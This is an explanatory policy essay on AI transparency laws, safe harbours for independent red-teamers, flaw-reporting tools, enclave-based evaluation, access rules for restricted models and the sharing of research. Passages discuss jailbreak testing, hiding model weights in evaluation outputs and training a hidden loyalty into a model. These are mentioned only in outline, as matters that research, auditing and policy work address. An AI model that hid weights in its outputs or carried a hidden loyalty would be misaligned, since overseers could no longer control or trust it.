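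Large developers have mostly been comfortable with the result. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes the industry as divided and reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 early, though it would have preferred federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. But technology lobbyists and venture capitalists fought New York's original bill hard, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

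A developer that already publishes its tests has an honest reason to want competitors to do the same, so company support doesn't show that a law is bad. The changes made during negotiations are more informative. They kept duties to publish but tended to remove provisions that gave officials more power or made violations expensive. New York dropped penalties ten times higher than those in the final law, along with the attorney general's access to full safety plans. California replaced SB 1047 with a law based on publication. The Illinois audit requirement is the main exception, though it lets the developer choose the auditor.

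The narrowing is less clear in Europe. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A narrow safety law also doesn't stop lawmakers from passing laws on other AI issues. Illinois had already acted on AI in hiring, deepfake pornography and the use of artists' voices before it passed SB 315.

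### The cost of compliance

Critics of these laws argue that paperwork takes money and staff from research and hurts small companies most. This objection has more force against the European rules, which apply to smaller developers than the American ones do. In the United States, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. It must still publish basic facts about its models (a system card is enough), report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers. The American laws don't apply to universities and start-ups that train smaller models.

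The objection is stronger for companies just above the threshold. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $20 billion. Both can afford the audit, but it takes a share of revenue 40 times larger from the smaller company.

Ball warns that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers only frontier models today will later cover ordinary ones, including those of firms that can't easily comply. He would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models. The states have partly done this by adding a revenue test. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

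Similar wording across the three states also keeps costs down, because a developer can use much the same documents in each. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so few large developers could avoid all three. A developer that complies in California would need to add more detail to its framework for New York, report incidents faster in New York and Illinois, and pay for the Illinois audit. These added costs are modest for a company that can spend $250 million on processors for a single training run.

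## Proposals to widen access for researchers, smaller users and poorer countries

The new AI laws give officials and auditors some access to what developers know, but give other people very little. An academic who wants to test a model's safeguards, a volunteer who wants to check their code with a restricted model, and a university that can't afford processors all still depend on what companies and governments choose to offer. Proposals to change this range from new terms of service to a treaty.

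### Protection for researchers whom nobody invited

Most large developers let the public use their models but forbid the tests that would show how the models fail. Bypassing a model's safeguards usually breaks the terms of service, even if the tester plans to report the result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen after he documented what he considered plagiarism by its image generator. A developer could also sue testers, since American law allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or get around copyright protections.

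Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises, which they call safe harbours:

- **Legal:** the developer won't sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws.
- **Technical:** the developer will make all reasonable efforts not to suspend such people, and will restore their accounts if it does so by mistake.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers were protected only if the company agreed that their research was legitimate.

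The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher and a criminal can send a model the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or nonprofit could vet its own researchers and give them access through its account, so the developer could trace any misuse to the institution. Meta has used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. As an alternative, they suggest that a developer could explain each suspension and let researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

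Suppose a linguist in Addis Ababa suspects that a chatbot's safeguards fail in Amharic. Researchers have found such weaknesses in other languages with little training data. At present, she could lose an account she needs for other work after her first hundred test prompts. If her university could authorise the study, she could run the tests, report what she found and publish three months later. But the developer might accept only a few famous universities as partners, and she would then have to rely on an appeal.

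The legal promise places little burden on developers and gives attackers almost no help, because a court can check afterwards whether someone followed the rules. The technical promise is riskier because suspension is one way to stop someone who repeatedly prompts a model for advice on weapons, and a lawsuit after an attack would come too late. Vetting by an institution therefore looks more suitable for tests involving biology or hacking, while an appeals process is probably enough for research on bias, privacy or copyright. Researchers studying these neglected subjects could gain the most, since the embedded assessors of 2026 work mainly on catastrophic risks.

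Neither promise protects researchers from prosecution. In some countries, it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, whatever the purpose. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. CyberScoop describes an industry framework that offers similar protection to people who study AI. HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published it in January, but it helps only where a developer adopts it.

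More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting safe harbours in March 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues endorsed the idea in their advice to California. OpenAI extended its own protections to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that other developers could do the same by contract without waiting for a law. The paper would deny protection to anyone who could not show they had followed the conditions.

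The promises also depend on which flaws a company accepts reports of. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, most of which do not develop frontier models. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that addressed the subject, about 90% accepted reports of model extraction (copying a company's model by studying its answers), but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A safe harbour tied to a policy that excludes jailbreaks would not cover the tests most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

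### One report for every affected company

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who wants to warn them all has to find and fill in a separate form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

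Their alternative, also called FLARE-AI, is free software that turns one submission into a report for many recipients:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question leads to instructions for contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
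2. The form then asks only questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other computer systems can process, and it suggests who should receive it.
4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases.

Researchers would save time, and small developers might hear about flaws that nobody would otherwise report to them. The main drawback is the security risk. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, but each recipient gives attackers another place where they could steal details of an unrepaired flaw. Large companies may also benefit more than small ones because they have the staff to connect the reports to their own systems.

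FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts, mostly from North America and Europe, including employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Several organisations agreed to receive its reports, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make developers fix the flaws reported to them.

### Studying a model without copying it

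Access to user records or a model's internals is harder to arrange because developers worry about their users' privacy and their own secrets. They can admit a few trusted people to a secure room, but the contracts and supervision would be hard to repeat for hundreds of academics. The nonprofit OpenMined has built PySyft, software that lets researchers query private data and receive only the answers.

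Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a project from 2023 with the French video site Dailymotion. It concerned a recommendation algorithm rather than a frontier model, but the same procedure could work for a chatbot's records. One request went as follows:

1. Dailymotion put private data on a secure server. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
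2. The company gave outside researchers invented data so that they could write and test their code.
3. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm promoted suggestive videos more than others. They submitted their code with an explanation of what it would do.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the request and approved it.
5. The code ran on the real data, and the researchers received the results without seeing the data.
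6. They reported that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The Christchurch Call, the international coalition against online extremism that had launched the project, put an account of the work on its website.

The researchers and the company avoided a lengthy legal review, which is often much of the cost of such work. But Dailymotion could have refused at the fourth step if it had expected an embarrassing answer. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that make companies accept important research. They cite an American bill under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to provide the data. If an AI developer did not want the Amharic researcher to succeed, a similar law for AI would help her more than any software could.

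Testing a model may require protecting the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. A set of questions about making a pathogen could be dangerous to share, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer's hardware, can protect both sides. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and the hardware issues a certificate showing that only the agreed program ran.

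AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024, using the old GPT-2 model and a public set of biology questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as small, and neither side had secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial that did involve secrets. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined has an interest in presenting its own software as a success.

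Both trials gave the evaluators more privacy than an ordinary interface would have, but the evaluators still only asked the model questions and read its answers. An enclave could in principle also run programs that examine a model's activations. The developer would then have to check that these programs did not hide pieces of the weights in their results. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could read AISI's code, which made this check possible. OpenMined has been working on ways for evaluators to keep their code private as well, which would make theft of the weights harder to detect.

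Beers and Toner believed in early 2025 that researchers had solved the basic scientific problems and that the remaining work was engineering. In its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government still asks for ways to prevent copying of weights and to verify which weights a system is running. That suggests developers can't yet buy a finished product for their most valuable models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers and evaluators agree on what black-box, grey-box and white-box access mean, and that security concerns should not hold up safety-critical tests. Common definitions would take very little effort and would let a small university see what it was applying for.

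### Rules for choosing who gets a restricted model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 to put them ahead of attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had proposed such an approach the year before, calling it "differential access". The idea leaves open which defenders should get access first, and Anthropic's choices favoured large organisations.

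Longpre and colleagues want developers to publish their criteria for selecting researchers, answer applications by a deadline, explain their decisions and hear appeals. The same rules would suit applications from hospitals and software maintainers. Developers could also reserve places for defenders with few resources and limit how long access is by invitation only.

The table applies these rules to two imaginary cases from 2026. One is a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program for reading medical scans. The other is a public hospital in Kenya that wants to check software written by its own staff.

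| Rule | Volunteer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Could have shown in April how many products depended on the program | Would have learned in April that it was too small, and in late June that the US government had approved only American organisations |
| A reply with reasons by a deadline | Could have stopped waiting and asked a larger project for help | Could have asked its health ministry to negotiate |
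| Independent appeal | Could have corrected a mistake about the program's importance | Could have challenged Anthropic's decision, but not the US government's |
| A 90-day limit on selection by invitation | Could have used an open application process from 6 July instead of 6 October | The same, if the US government allowed it |
| Reserved places | Would probably have got access in spring | Might have got access in spring, but would have needed help with repairs |

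The volunteer gains from every rule, because the main obstacle was a company's private judgement. From April, Anthropic let maintainers ask for access, but applicants who don't know the criteria can't make a good case. The hospital gains much less, because a developer's appeals panel can't overrule a government. Foreign defenders would need the US government to publish its own criteria and a date for reviewing each restriction. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that treating access as a national security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

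The 90-day limit in the table would only stop a developer from choosing users by invitation. The developer would then have to open applications or publish its reasons for waiting, and it could still reject applicants who failed its checks. A time limit could be dangerous if it forced a developer to release a model before the safeguards were ready, but this one would not require that.

A longer list of approved organisations also creates more chances for theft. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18% with 200 organisations and about 86% with 2,000. A stolen account does less damage than stolen weights, since the developer can close it, but the risk is a good reason to expand a programme in stages. A developer can also publish its approval criteria without revealing how it detects false applications.

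Reserving places also costs money. If Anthropic had set aside a tenth of the $100 million in free use it promised to Glasswing, 500 small organisations could have had $20,000 each, enough for up to 160 million tokens of output at Mythos Preview's price. Labour is the harder expense, because a volunteer who receives 50 reports of serious flaws may need months to fix them. A reserved place should therefore come with paid help.

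Anthropic adopted some of these rules when it opened applications in October, but it kept wide discretion over who gets access.

### Public computing programmes

A university may be free to study an open-weight model but lack the computers to run it. Governments can help by buying processors or paying part of the cost of renting them. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers computing time and credits for developers' services. California's SB 53 called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but did not fund the cluster. India subsidises rented processors for start-ups and researchers.

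The cost depends on what people want to do. At early 2025 prices, $25 million would buy 1,000 Nvidia H100 processors, not counting electricity and servers. Eight of them can run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the cluster could serve 125 research groups at once. But it would need almost eight years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. Public computing on this scale can therefore help many people examine and adapt models, but it can't produce a competitor to OpenAI.

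The benefits also depend on what developers release. A public cluster is of little use for studying Claude's internals if Anthropic does not release the weights, and researchers who use credits for a developer's own service remain subject to its terms. A law against powerful open weights would remove much of the reason for building the cluster. Some people might use public machines to remove an open model's safeguards, so the operators would have to vet projects and monitor how the machines are used. Longpre and colleagues suggest that NAIRR could also help choose the institutions that authorise safety researchers, which would let one application cover both permission and computing.

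The best argument against spending public money on computing is that people may not be short of processors. A poor country could spend $25 million on a cluster and find that it has too few engineers to use it. Public computing makes most sense where there are already trained researchers who need more hardware.

### What countries would share

International benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to give more countries access to the economic and social gains from AI. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe both words as contested. "Sharing" can disguise dependence on a foreign supplier, and "benefits" can hide that companies made their profits partly from other people's resources. Proposals differ widely in what they would provide.

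- **Money.** Under a "windfall clause", an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. This creates no security risk, but poorer countries receive nothing until the profits arrive. If a company one day earned $500 billion in a year and gave away 10%, six billion people would get about $8 each.
- **Use of models.** A developer could offer cheap or free access to its service. People would benefit quickly, but the developer or its government could cut them off, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June 2026.
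- **The means to build AI.** Chips, training, data and open weights would give countries more independence. They would also spread capabilities that could be misused, and rich countries guard them most closely.
- **A say in decisions.** Poorer countries could help decide which models to restrict and for how long. This costs little money, but the leading countries and companies would have to give up some control.

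According to Wiaterek and Snoeij, governments of poorer countries emphasise control and sovereignty. The most practical offers of access, however, tend to serve the country that makes them. For example, the United States could share AI to strengthen its alliances, and recipients might then have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Other countries already get open weights from Chinese companies without a treaty. A company can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so access is more secure than with a subscription, but recipients can't compel the company to publish the next version.

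Earlier agreements give little reason for optimism. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit everyone, yet a few powers still dominate it. Wiaterek and Snoeij identify four obstacles to sharing AI: governments treat it as a security matter, countries lack common rules on access and intellectual property, companies see little profit in poorer markets, and many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use what they receive.

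Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with bargaining power should lead. India, for instance, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could require companies to provide computing or training for local developers in return for access to its customers. This is more realistic than an appeal to generosity, but India might bargain mainly for itself. A small country with few customers would need to join a regional group. Wiaterek and Snoeij present these ideas as directions for research, not as a tested scheme.

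Proposals to widen access conflict most with safety when they involve sharing the means to build AI. Secure enclaves might eventually reduce this conflict by letting a model run in, for example, a Kenyan data centre without letting anyone there copy the weights. Kenya would gain local service and some protection for its data, but it would still depend on the developer for updates and permission to use the model. A country that wanted independence could reasonably see this as only a partial solution.

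### How much AI research to make public

The most ambitious proposal would open up the research itself. AI 2040, a scenario with a set of policy plans, describes an agreement in which the United States and China limit the pace of AI development and inspect each other's data centres. It considers how much the public should see under that agreement. In the first three options below, people could still use finished models, and the weights would stay guarded. The last column gives AI 2040's rough guesses at how much of the progress in training methods would leak.

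| Option | What outsiders would see | Share of methods leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nearly all code, experiments and results | 67% |
| Filtered publication | Inspectors' reports, with sensitive parts removed | 47% |
| Secrecy | Finished models, but almost nothing about how developers made them | 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | No new research to see | Not applicable |

Under full publication, anyone could buy time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. A university in Ghana would have the same kind of access as a developer's own staff, though it would still have to pay. To protect the weights, the data centres would release only about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything they released. A one-terabyte file of weights would take nearly 12 days to extract at that rate, so the limit would give inspectors time to notice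 a theft but would not prevent one by itself.

AI 2040 favours full publication mainly because it would improve decisions. A government that wants to know whether a new training method is safe currently has to ask people at the companies it regulates, since few others have seen the evidence. If it were public, academics and competitors could find mistakes in it. Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model. And it could weaken the race between developers, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can read immediately. Bostrom feared in 2017 that sharing code would intensify the race, but AI 2040, unlike him, assumes an enforced limit on the speed of research.

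That assumption is also the option's greatest weakness. If a country or company were running a secret project outside the agreement, it would get most of the methods it needed from published research. Leading developers would lose their main advantage over competitors and would probably oppose the plan. Companies may also avoid some safety tests if they can't keep embarrassing results private.

Filtered publication would keep researchers and inspectors inside a secure site and let approved reports out. METR's work inside Anthropic resembles this on a small scale. The public would have to trust a few overworked inspectors to find every flaw in a company's safety argument, and to report a problem that their own government preferred to ignore. Methods would not stay very secret either, because researchers would remember them when they went home.

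Secrecy would deal with those leaks by keeping researchers and inspectors on site without outside contact. Few scientists would accept such terms, and outsiders could hardly tell whether the people in charge were making a safe model or an obedient one. This option should most worry people who fear an AI-enabled coup. A ban on large-scale research would avoid the choice between publication and leaks, but it would also give up any benefits new models could bring to medicine or science, including for people who have benefited little from AI so far.

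If the guesses in the table are roughly right, moving from secrecy to filtered reports would leak another 33% of the methods, and moving from there to full publication would leak another 20%. A government that had already accepted the first leak might accept the second in exchange for a much better informed public. But the people who made these guesses acknowledge that they are not security experts, and no country has tried any of these arrangements for frontier AI. A government that expects rivals to cheat has good reason to want better estimates before it publishes its methods, because it can't take them back.
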